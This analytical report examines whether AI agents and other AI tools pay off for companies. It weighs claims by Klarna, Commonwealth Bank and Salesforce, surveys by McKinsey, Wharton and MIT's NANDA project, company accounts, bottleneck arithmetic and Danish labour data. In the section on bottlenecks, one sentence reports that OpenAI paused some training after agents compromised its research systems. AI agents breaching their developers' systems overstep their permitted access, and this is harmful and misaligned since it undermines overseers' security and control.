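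The value of a resolution depends on what would have happened without the agent. If the customer would have found the answer on the website, the firm gains almost nothing. If the agent persuades a customer to stay who was about to leave, and that customer brings in $300 of profit a year, the resolution may be worth $300.

Vendors often compare their fee with the average cost of a contact handled by an employee. Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* puts that average at about $10 to $15, a rough figure that will vary greatly by country and industry. But the average includes the hard cases. If the average is $12 and cost is proportional to time, an easy contact in the example above costs $6.67. An agent that charges $0.99 then saves $5.68 per easy contact, about half of the $11.01 that the average suggests.

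The gain is smaller where labour is cheap. At $30 an hour, the 50 easy contacts in the example take $125 of staff time. Fees of $0.99 each would leave a gain of $75.50, and fees of $2 would leave $25. If ten of those customers then phoned and each took five minutes of an employee's time, those calls would cost $25 and cancel the gain at the $2 fee, assuming the vendor still billed for those ten contacts.

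### Klarna's 853 workers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about agents in customer service. Early in 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries, according to Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*.

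Klarna measured the number of chats and converted it into the work of 700 people. Dividing the chats by the workers gives about 3,300 per worker per month, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. That pace is demanding, though possible for people who handle several chats at once, so Klarna doesn't seem to have inflated the figure by assuming slow staff. It may still have counted chats that customers wouldn't have started if they had to wait for a person.

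The conversion from enquiries to staff has also changed over time. By November 2025, Klarna put the agent's work at the equivalent of 853 staff and the saving at about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, reports that the agent handled about 1.3 million enquiries a month, the work of around 800 people. That is half as many enquiries per worker as in the first month. The later enquiries may have been harder, or Klarna may have counted them differently. The rise from 700 to 853 staff therefore doesn't show that the agent helped more customers.

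Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000, which Computer Weekly attributes to employees leaving and AI taking on their work. That fall and these figures largely cover different people, although they are often connected. The workforce total covers the whole company, and outside contractors employed most of Klarna's customer-service workers. Some of the saving on wages went to the remaining staff. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had promised them faster pay rises in return for using AI, according to Fortune (2024).

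In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Sacra describes a plan to offer human service as a VIP benefit and to recruit Klarna's own customers to work on demand. An analyst quoted by CX Dive called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and said that customers had complained of generic answers. Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not dropped and that the agent's ratings were on par with those of human staff, though equal ratings are weak evidence if the agent gets the easy questions.

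Klarna gave up the idea that it could do without human service, but it kept its agent, whose claimed workload grew after the company started recruiting people. News reports often wrongly present the hiring as Klarna abandoning the agent. Klarna hasn't published what the added staff cost. Without that figure and the cost of the agent itself, the $60 million is at best a gross saving.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

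Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller claim and had to withdraw it within weeks. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said its assessment had not adequately accounted for all the relevant business considerations, and told the 45 workers they could keep their jobs.

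Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts about the cut beforehand. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, which is the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. Breaks, waiting and paperwork might raise that to 12 or 15 people. To fill 45 jobs, the calls would have to last 51 minutes each. The bank may have had other reasons for thinking it needed fewer people, but the calls it said the bot had removed don't come close to explaining the cut.

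The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bot may have answered 2,000 calls a week while something else brought in 3,000 more. In that case, the bot was useful because the queues would have been longer without it. But cutting the jobs was a mistake, because the staff had more calls to answer than before.

### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

The largest claim came from Salesforce, which sells such agents. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce later explained that its agent had reduced the number of support cases, that it had stopped replacing support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into other work, such as sales. The company therefore saved fewer than 4,000 salaries, because it still paid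 the employees it moved.

A year later, the published evidence was still about enquiries rather than jobs. When Salesforce launched the Help Agent, it said the agents on its own help site had handled 4.3 million enquiries and resolved 70% of them, or about three million. It didn't say how many of those customers would otherwise have contacted an employee.

Three million resolutions can hardly account for 4,000 jobs. If each job cost $100,000 a year, the cut would save $400 million a year. One year's savings would be about $133 for every resolution so far, for something Salesforce sells for $2. Some resolutions may well have saved hours of an engineer's time, but many enquiries on a help site replace a search rather than a call. It is more likely that other changes account for much of the reduction, or that the agent did work that the count of enquiries leaves out. Salesforce would have to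 publish the number of cases people handled, their difficulty and the hours spent on them before and after to settle the matter.

### What a sound count includes

None of the three companies published enough to calculate a return. A firm can estimate its own by starting with the cost of the human work the agent replaced, then subtracting the cost of the agent and of any problems it caused. If an agent handles 10,000 contacts in a month without passing them to an employee, and an employee would have cost $4 for each, the replaced work would have cost $40,000.

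| Line | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Headline saving | 10,000 × $4 | $40,000 |
| Customers who would not have contacted a person anyway | 1,500 × $4 | −$6,000 |
| Repeat contacts that reach staff | 1,200 × $8 | −$9,600 |
| Vendor's fees | 10,000 × $0.99 | −$9,900 |
| Mistaken refunds and compensation | 50 × $40 | −$2,000 |
| Extra customers lost | 20 × $150 profit | −$3,000 |
| Staff who check and update the agent | | −$5,000 |
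| Net gain | | $4,500 |

The agent still saves money, but only about a ninth of the headline figure. Repeat contacts cost more than the original ones here because the customer has to explain what went wrong. To find repeat contacts, the firm has to match customers across chat, email and phone, ideally over at least a week.

The number of lost customers is the least certain figure in the calculation and can easily determine whether there is a net gain. If 50 customers leave (one for every 200 contained contacts) instead of 20, the gain falls to zero. The firm can't get this number from transcripts, but it can estimate it by sending a random share of customers straight to a person and comparing what both groups buy over the following months. The comparison may favour the agent, since some customers will stay because they got an answer at midnight. Satisfaction ratings arrive sooner and are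 a useful warning, but the firm shouldn't put a separate money value on them if it already counts the customers who leave.

Legal liability needs its own estimate because it is too rare to show up in an ordinary month. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The sum was trivial for an airline, but an agent that gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 passengers could cost about C$8 million.

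The remaining human cost is also easy to underestimate, because the people who stay handle the hard contacts and may need more training and higher pay. In the case-mix example, a 10% rise in their hourly wage would add the equivalent of 65 minutes to the 650 that remain, cutting the saving from 28% to about 21%.

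## What do surveys and company accounts show about returns?

Companies choose which figures to publish about their own agents. But surveys put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people, and listed companies have to publish accounts in good years and bad. By late 2026, 80% of business leaders in one survey reported a positive return on AI, while a widely quoted study claimed that 95% of organisations had no return. Most of the numbers are compatible once you know who answered and what they were asked, but none of them measures the return on agents alone.

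### McKinsey's 80% and 37%

Every year, the consultancy McKinsey surveys how companies use AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report answers collected online from 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June, weighted by each country's share of world GDP.

Of these respondents, 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity, and 37% said that it had contributed at least something to their organisation's EBIT. The EBIT figure was 39% in the previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), but with samples of this size a two-point change could easily be chance. About 6% were what McKinsey calls high performers, who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant, the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots rose from 38% to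 44%, so wider use had not yet led more respondents to report a contribution to EBIT.

The 80% who reported improved productivity are a share of only the respondents who use AI in their own work, about 1,490 of the 1,719. Of everyone surveyed, the share is closer to 70%. McKinsey asked AI users "which of the following describe your experience?" and listed improved productivity as one option, so choosing it doesn't show whether a person saved ten minutes a week or ten hours.

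The 37% is a share of survey respondents, though others often present it as a share of companies. Several respondents may work for the same company. The mistake appears in the summary of Estrada (2026), *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done*, and in a McKinsey partner's comment printed in the survey report. More than a quarter of the respondents who use AI at work were middle managers or more junior staff, and many of them would have little idea what affects EBIT.

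Respondents reported more gains within departments. Among those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had lowered costs there in the past year, though most of those put the reduction at 10% or less. Savings like these are hard to detect in company-wide results. If supply chain management makes up 5% of a company's costs and AI cuts that portion by 5%, total costs fall by 0.25%. In a company with a 10% profit margin, EBIT would rise by about 2%, which is well within normal year-to-year variation.

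McKinsey advises other companies to learn from the high performers, which are more likely to redesign their workflows and more than three times as likely to use agents at scale in most departments. This advice is based on answers from 92 people, and McKinsey sells help with such redesigns. High performers are also twice as likely to have a set process for measuring what AI achieves. Part of that link comes from how McKinsey defined the group, because a company that doesn't measure AI's effects can hardly credit AI with 5% of EBIT.

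### Does measuring growth raise returns?

Leaders at large American companies were more positive about returns in October. *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) presents a survey of 1,416 people by Wharton and the market research firm GBK Collective. Among leaders, from managers to chief executives, 80% reported a positive ROI from AI and 28% a strongly positive one.

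A year earlier, Wharton and GBK Collective had reported positive returns at three in four companies. That survey asked only about generative AI, and its respondents were more than 800 senior leaders, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The rise to 80% may therefore partly reflect a different question and different respondents.

In 2026 the researchers also surveyed entry-level and mid-level employees to compare their views with those of leaders (Knowledge at Wharton, *2026 AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Among leaders, 73% said that AI had significantly changed workflows, compared with 58% of employees, and 78% said that employees received adequate training, compared with 56% of employees. The 80% figure comes from leaders, who see more of the company but are also judging their own decisions.

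The headline finding is that strong ROI was nearly three times as common where departments judged AI by its effect on growth as where they looked only at efficiency (35% against 13%). The same gap could appear even if measuring growth had no effect, so the finding doesn't by itself show that a company should start measuring it.

Suppose an agent costs $100,000 a year, saves staff time that lets the firm cut spending by $110,000, and brings in $60,000 of extra profit from sales. A department that counts only the savings will report an ROI of 10%, while one that also counts the profit from sales will report 70%. Only the second department's leader is likely to call the return strong, although the agent is the same in both cases.

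Success could also come before the measurement, since a department that notices its agent winning customers has good reason to start counting them. And measuring growth could cause better returns, because a team judged on sales will look for uses of AI that increase sales.

Two other results from the survey make such explanations hard to rule out, because they show even larger gaps for things that probably matter less. Among organisations with a chief AI officer, 58% reported strong ROI, compared with 24% of those that gave the job to an existing executive. Among companies with one approved AI platform, 50% reported strong ROI, compared with 9% of those still experimenting with several. Choosing a single platform can hardly make strong returns five times as common. More likely, companies settle on a platform once their experiments have worked, and the companies furthest along also appoint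 AI chiefs and measure growth.

A company could test whether tracking growth as well as efficiency raises returns by telling a random half of its departments to track both, then measuring savings and sales in every department. Surveys alone can show that successful companies do many things at once, but not which of those things raise returns. PwC's *Want ROI from AI?* claims that the most "AI-fit" companies get 7.2 times as much revenue and efficiency from AI as others do, and also advises readers to aim for growth. PwC sells advice on AI, and its measure of fitness includes investment, which companies tend to increase when AI is already producing returns.

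### What executives tell economists

The largest careful survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects. It asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of its four panels. Paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors, but the American and British panels don't pay their members, and staff check their identities.

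The economists asked executives how AI had changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%, and 89% of executives chose no impact. Counting changes of less than 5% as 2.5% and larger ones as 7.5%, the economists estimated an average gain of 0.29%. The executives expected a further gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%.

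The 89% includes firms that don't use AI, which made up 31% of all firms surveyed. If all the reported effects came from firms that do use it, about 16% of those firms reported one. *Firm Data on AI* also uses a broad definition of AI that includes machine learning, robotics and self-driving vehicles, and only 41% of firms were using language models to generate text. Sales per employee can also stay flat when a firm benefits. If an agent lets a firm cancel a $400,000 outsourcing contract, profit rises but sales and staff numbers stay the same.

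Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed almost 750 finance executives in the United States at about the same time, and asked about productivity in two ways. When they asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and worked out the gain from those answers:

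Implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

This came to 0.6%, a third of what the same executives had reported directly. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is mostly a delay, because better work takes time to bring in revenue. They point out that the executives' forecasts for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8%, the same as what the executives reported for 2025.

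That is possible, but forecasts about AI have a poor record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The direct answer may also have been a general impression, which people tend to revise when they have to think about revenue and staff separately.

The small amounts that the finance executives' firms spent on AI help explain why so many firms see no effect. The median firm had revenue of $46 million, spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026. A net gain of $20,000 on the 2025 spending would be an ROI of 1,000%, but it would be only 0.04% of revenue, too little for an executive to notice in the sales figures.

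Baslandze and colleagues also give some support to the idea that growth matters. Implied gains were most closely linked to investing in AI for new products or for reaching customers, rather than for cutting costs. But they calculated these gains from revenue, so their method favours firms that use AI to sell more.

### Positive returns that have not paid back

For *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve*, PYMNTS surveyed 60 senior technology executives in June 2026, all at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Between 90% and 100% of them, depending on the industry, rated the past year's ROI on new AI tools as positive, but only 5% to 10% said they were getting a full return. At least half in every industry group expected full payback to take five to six years.

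Both answers can be true of one project. Suppose a company spends $1 million to set up an agent that then earns $180,000 a year after running costs. An executive could fairly call that a positive return in the first year, even though the company would still have $820,000 left to recover at the end of it. Payback takes about five and a half years. At a discount rate of 10%, the net present value after six years is about −$216,000, so the company would have done better over that period with an investment returning 10% a year.

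Sixty people in three industry groups is a very small sample. If the groups were equal in size, the 5% to 10% with a full return would be one or two people in each. These executives also make their companies' AI decisions, so they were rating their own choices. A payback period of five or six years is much longer than the life of any current model, so the estimate depends on how much of the work the company can reuse with later models.

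### Where the 95% came from

The most quoted figure about returns on AI is also one of the least well supported. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. They worked with Project NANDA, a group that came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public.

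The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations got with two kinds of tool:

| Stage reached | General chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom right corner, including the 40% that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but didn't pilot it. Of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, a quarter succeeded (5% out of 20%), compared with four in five of those that piloted a general chatbot.

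A tool can also miss the last stage and still produce a return. Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Their appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable KPIs. Under either definition, a tool that saved a little money could count as a failure, as BigDATAwire pointed out. The researchers took these figures from interviews, not company accounts, and call them "directionally accurate".

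If the 5% comes from the 52 organisations, it amounts to two or three of them, and the true share among similar organisations could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. The AI commentator Sanders objected that such a small sample, partly recruited at conferences, can't represent businesses in general.

The study also measured ROI only six months after a pilot, while large companies took nine months or longer to go from a pilot to full use. Because the research ended in June 2025, a pilot had to finish by the end of 2024 to get its full six months. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short and that their success rates may therefore be too low.

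Project NANDA also had a stake in the study's diagnosis, because it develops technology that lets agents find and work with one another. The study attributes failure mainly to tools that don't learn or remember, and presents systems like NANDA's as part of what comes next.

The figure became less accurate as it spread because the unit being counted kept changing. The study itself refers to 95% of organisations and soon after to 5% of "integrated AI pilots". Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) refers to investments instead, and PPC Land to initiatives that fail. These units are not interchangeable. If a hundred organisations each run ten pilots and each has one that works, 90% of pilots fail but every organisation has a success.

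The study is only a rough sign that few organisations were making lasting use of a specialised AI tool by early 2025. It covers tools from 2024 and early 2025, so it provides very little evidence about agents in December 2026.

### One company, six answers

People at a single company could give nearly all of these survey answers and all be correct. For example, suppose a company has an EBIT of $50 million. A year ago, it spent $3 million building an agent that now saves $800,000 a year, after running costs, by replacing outside contractors.

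| Question | Who asked whom | Share saying yes | Answer at this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI made you more productive? | Tinkoff and colleagues, people who use AI at work | 80% | Yes, says an employee who works with the agent |
| Is the ROI positive? | Wharton and GBK Collective, leaders | 80% | Yes, says the head of the department |
| Are you getting a full return? | PYMNTS, technology executives | 5–10% | No, not for almost three more years |
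| Has AI contributed to EBIT? | Tinkoff and colleagues, staff at all levels | 37% | Perhaps, since it now adds 1.6% a year |
| Has it contributed 5% or more, with significant value? | Tinkoff and colleagues, staff at all levels | 6% | No |
| Has AI changed sales per employee? | Yotzov and colleagues, senior executives | 11% | No, because sales and staff numbers are the same |

Survey answers about returns depend on whether the question is about a person, a project or the whole firm, and on whether any gain counts or the firm must first recover what it spent. They also depend on who responds. An employee knows how the work feels, a department head knows the project, and a finance chief knows the firm's totals but may not know what caused them.

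Most of the survey questions also cover every kind of AI, so a company could lose money on its agents and still report a good return on AI because its chatbots or fraud-detection software are doing well. Wharton and GBK found that 67% of companies used agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously.

Readers cannot easily guess how a sponsor's interests affect the results. McKinsey and Project NANDA both published discouraging figures, but a firm that sells a remedy for poor returns can benefit from low figures as much as a product vendor can from high ones. The economists who worked with central banks had the least to sell and found the smallest effects.

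### Slok's "zero financial payoff"

Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, relies on company accounts because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. On 26 October, Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*, reported Slok's warning that many firms are getting no financial return from AI and his view that "mainstream corporate America is pulling back" on AI spending.

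The main evidence is profit margins. According to Slok's figures, published by Fortune (2026) in July, margins at the seven big technology companies rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stayed at around 10%. Peck reported that revenue per worker at those 493 companies was also flat.

A margin of around 10% is consistent with AI having no effect, but also with AI earning a good return on a small amount of spending. In McKinsey's survey, 28% of respondents said their organisation spent more than a tenth of its technology budget on AI. Suppose a company spends 4% of its revenue on technology and a tenth of that on AI, or 0.4% of revenue. If the AI earns an ROI of 50% within the year, the company's margin rises from 10% to 10.2%. The ROI would have to be 250% to lift the margin to 11%.

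Flat margins don't show that AI has had no effect, because much larger forces also act on margins. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that margins in health care have halved since 2015, and most of that decade came before companies used AI agents. Duprey (2026), in *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, cites another of Slok's figures, a 14% fall in revenue per employee since 2023 among the smaller companies in the Russell 2000 index. Few people would conclude from this that AI made those workers 14% less productive.

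Competition can also keep margins flat even when AI produces a return. Suppose every insurer buys a similar agent, costs fall by one point of revenue, and competition makes the insurers pass the whole saving on to customers through lower premiums. Margins stay at 10%. But an insurer that didn't buy the agent would have to match the lower premiums with its old costs, and its margin would fall to about 9%, so the agent was worth buying even though it didn't raise margins.

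Because margins stayed flat across the 493 companies, AI can't have raised them much overall unless other changes lowered them by about as much. Slok cares most about whether AI companies deserve their share prices. Investors who pay those prices are assuming that customers will eventually earn much more from AI, so flat margins are a warning whatever the cause. He was more cautious in an earlier Apollo note, *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, which allows for effects that take time to appear.

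In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year, which also casts doubt on the claim that companies are pulling back. Respondents answered by early June, so some may have changed their plans by October.

### Why accounts have no line for AI

An investor who wants to check a company's claims about AI will not find the gains listed in its accounts, because accounts sort money by type, such as sales, wages and rent, not by what caused the amounts to change.

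| Effect of an agent | Where it appears in the accounts | What else changes the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invoices from contractors | Operating costs | Amount of work, contractors' prices |
| Extra sales | Revenue | Prices, advertising, competitors |
| A vacancy the firm no longer needs to fill | Nowhere | |
| A fraud that didn't happen | Nowhere | |
| The agent's subscription | Operating costs, usually with other software | Every other software contract |

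An accountant could add a line for AI gains only by estimating the counterfactual, and auditors would have little to check the estimate against.

Costs and gains also tend to fall in different years. The finance executives in Baslandze and colleagues' study expected large firms to put 55% of their 2026 AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, compared with 64% for smaller firms. Companies generally record this spending as an expense immediately, so training staff this year lowers this year's profit even if the benefits arrive next year.

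### The national figures

Economy-wide data avoid some of these problems, because gains that a company passes on to its customers still count as output. But in November 2026 Peck reported that AI was not yet clearly visible in US productivity figures either. Baslandze and colleagues note that US productivity picked up in 2024 and 2025 and that some people partly credit AI, though its role is unclear.

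The gain from AI that American executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues works out to less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The finance executives' answers imply about 0.6 points for 2025, which would be more than a quarter of the long-run average of about 2.1% a year. Even the larger figure would be hard to detect, since productivity growth often changes by more than that for other reasons.

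Forecasts of AI's eventual effect on productivity differ widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add at most 0.66% to US total factor productivity over ten years, and Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who estimate that generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. A gain as large as the Goldman Sachs estimate should show up in the national figures within a few years of starting, but one as small as Acemoglu's might never be distinguishable from ordinary variation.

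## Why do gains by individual workers so often fail to reach profit?

A worker can finish a task in half the time without increasing the employer's profit. This is how 80% of AI users in McKinsey's survey could report higher productivity while only 37% of respondents saw any contribution to operating profit. A slower stage of the process may hold up the faster work, the worker may spend the saved time on things that don't raise profit, or the output may create extra work for a colleague. The savings may also go to customers and suppliers, or the profit may come later. A company needs to know which of these applies, because hiring more reviewers can relieve a slow review stage but won't help if the savings all go to the AI vendor.

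### A fast stage in a slow process

Suppose writing code takes up a share *s* of the time needed to deliver a piece of software, and an agent makes coding *k* times as fast. The other work still takes 1 − s of the old time, and coding now takes s/k, so:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/k]

Speeding up one step of a process saves time only on that step, so the overall gain depends on the step's share of the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If coding takes 30% of delivery time and becomes three times as fast, delivery takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the old time, so it is 1.25 times as fast.

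| Coding becomes | Coding is 30% of delivery time | Coding is 60% of delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.37 | 2.17 |
| Instant | 1.43 | 2.50 |

In the first column, even a perfect agent could make delivery at most 1.43 times as fast. Raising the coding speedup from threefold to tenfold might take several generations of models, and it would make delivery only another 10% faster.

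The formula follows one project through its stages, but a team with many projects under way can gain even less. If its testers are already at their limit of ten features a week, the programmers can triple their output and the team will still release only ten a week, while the backlog of untested features grows. Brian Elliott of Charter described something similar to Peck, saying that AI has made writing code faster but hasn't sped up working out what to do with it.

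AI laboratories are a good place to look for this effect, because their staff use agents heavily and skilfully. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

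Suppose a researcher spends half the week on each of these two kinds of work, and agents remove 79% of the hours from one half and 25% from the other. The work then takes 0.105 + 0.375 = 0.48 of a week, which is about 2.1 times as fast. If agents removed 79% of all the hours, it would be 4.8 times as fast. The harder work grows from half of the researcher's time to 78%. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. The example also overstates the speedup, because it assumes that failed attempts take none of the researcher's time.

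Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with labour, and OpenAI names computing power as one. The company also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in July 2026, while it strengthened its safeguards after agents compromised its research systems. Faster programmers would have done little to shorten that pause unless they were working on the safeguards.

At Google DeepMind, for example, AI wrote most of the production code, but in October 2026 the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google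 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they may rest on different evidence. The October finding relied on an index of model capability that had risen at a steady rate, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview and may have had newer work in mind. AI could also contribute greatly to progress without speeding it up, if each step is harder than the last and the laboratory would otherwise have slowed down. The October report deserves more weight because it relies on a measurement, but it is still weak evidence about ordinary companies, since few of them depend so heavily on scarce computing power.

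The main objection to the bottleneck explanation is that agents can speed up the slow stages too. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's agents also completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, though the company cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand over. When code is quick to write, a team can also build three versions of a feature and let customers choose, instead of spending a month debating which one to build.

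A bottleneck also limits speed more than it limits savings. If coding takes up 30% of a team's paid hours and becomes three times as fast, the team needs 20% fewer hours, whether or not its software comes out sooner. That saving becomes profit only if the company cuts those hours from its payroll or uses them for work that brings in more money.

### Saved hours that vanish into the working day

The best evidence on what happens to saved hours comes from Denmark, where the state keeps monthly records of employees' earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked these records to surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI seemed especially able to help, such as accounting, customer support and software development. They used chatbots, mainly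 ChatGPT, so the results provide little direct evidence about agents in December 2026.

Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about one hour in Denmark's usual 37-hour week. Trials in some of the same occupations had often found productivity gains of more than 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the gap to the trials' concentration on occupations with the most to gain and to many ordinary workers not getting the support that trial participants do.

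Hardly any of the gain reached workers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's release. They found almost no difference and ruled out an average effect above 1%. They estimate that 3–7% of the productivity gain became higher earnings. For someone who earns $60,000 and becomes 2.8% more productive, that is a raise of $50 to $118 a year.

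Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, extended the records to December 2024 and again found effects on earnings and hours centred on zero. This time they could rule out only effects above 2%, which is a weak limit when the average time saving is 2.8%. The results for heavy users are more informative, since earnings did not rise measurably even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains.

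The gains did not reach workers' wages, but they might have gone to employers. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut jobs or wage bills relative to other workplaces, though they could still have gained by selling more or better work. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their financial data on firms end in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, so their study leaves open whether the gains reached profit.

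Among chatbot users in the survey, 85% said they put saved time into other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks (they could give more than one answer). These self-reports suggest that few workers took the saved time as leisure, contrary to popular belief. The realisation rate depends on what the other tasks were worth. An accountant who uses the hour to chase unpaid bills brings in money, but adding colour to a spreadsheet probably doesn't.

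Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks as a result. Of all the new tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. This work may be necessary, but a company that counts the hours AI saves on drafting should subtract the time workers spend checking the output.

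Time saved by agents could be more likely to reach profit than time saved by chatbots, because agents can save it in larger blocks. If a chatbot saves 37 people one hour a week each, the total equals a full-time worker's week, but no manager can reassign 37 separate hours. If an agent takes over one person's whole queue of invoices, all 37 hours come from one job, so the company can leave a vacancy unfilled or give that person different work. The Danish results are a reason to ask how scattered an agent's savings will be, but they don't show that every agent's savings will disappear.

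### Work passed to colleagues

A person who uses AI can also save time by making more work for others. Suppose an employee saves an hour by having an agent write a report, but the report is vague and each of its three readers spends an extra half-hour making sense of it. The company loses half an hour overall, even though the employee truthfully reports saving an hour.

*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer et al., 2025) popularised the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and recipients said each instance took almost two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000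 staff.

The $9 million figure is shaky because it relies on recipients' estimates of their own time, and they may not know whether AI wrote the work that annoyed them. People also wrote poor reports before AI, so recipients would have spent some of the two hours deciphering those even without AI. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, sells coaching to companies and benefits if they think their staff need help with AI.

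Even at face value, the $9 million cost is smaller than it sounds. Spread over 10,000 people, it is about $900 each per year, or 20 minutes a week at $60 an hour and 46 weeks a year. The Danish chatbot users reported saving about an hour a week, so workslop on this scale would cancel a third of that gain.

The Danish survey also offers stronger evidence that AI makes work for people who don't use it, because it covers a representative sample and doesn't rely on respondents putting a monetary value on their annoyance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Across all 11 occupations, 4% of non-users reported new work. Humlum and Vestergaard did not measure how many hours this work took.

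In software, the extra work falls on whoever reviews the code. Lobentanzer cites field experiments with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which developers completed 13–22% more proposed changes per week at Microsoft and 7.5–9% more at Accenture, though these estimates are imprecise. A colleague usually has to read each change before it goes into the product. If each review takes as long as before, reviewers have up to 22% more work, which won't show up in a count of changes alone.

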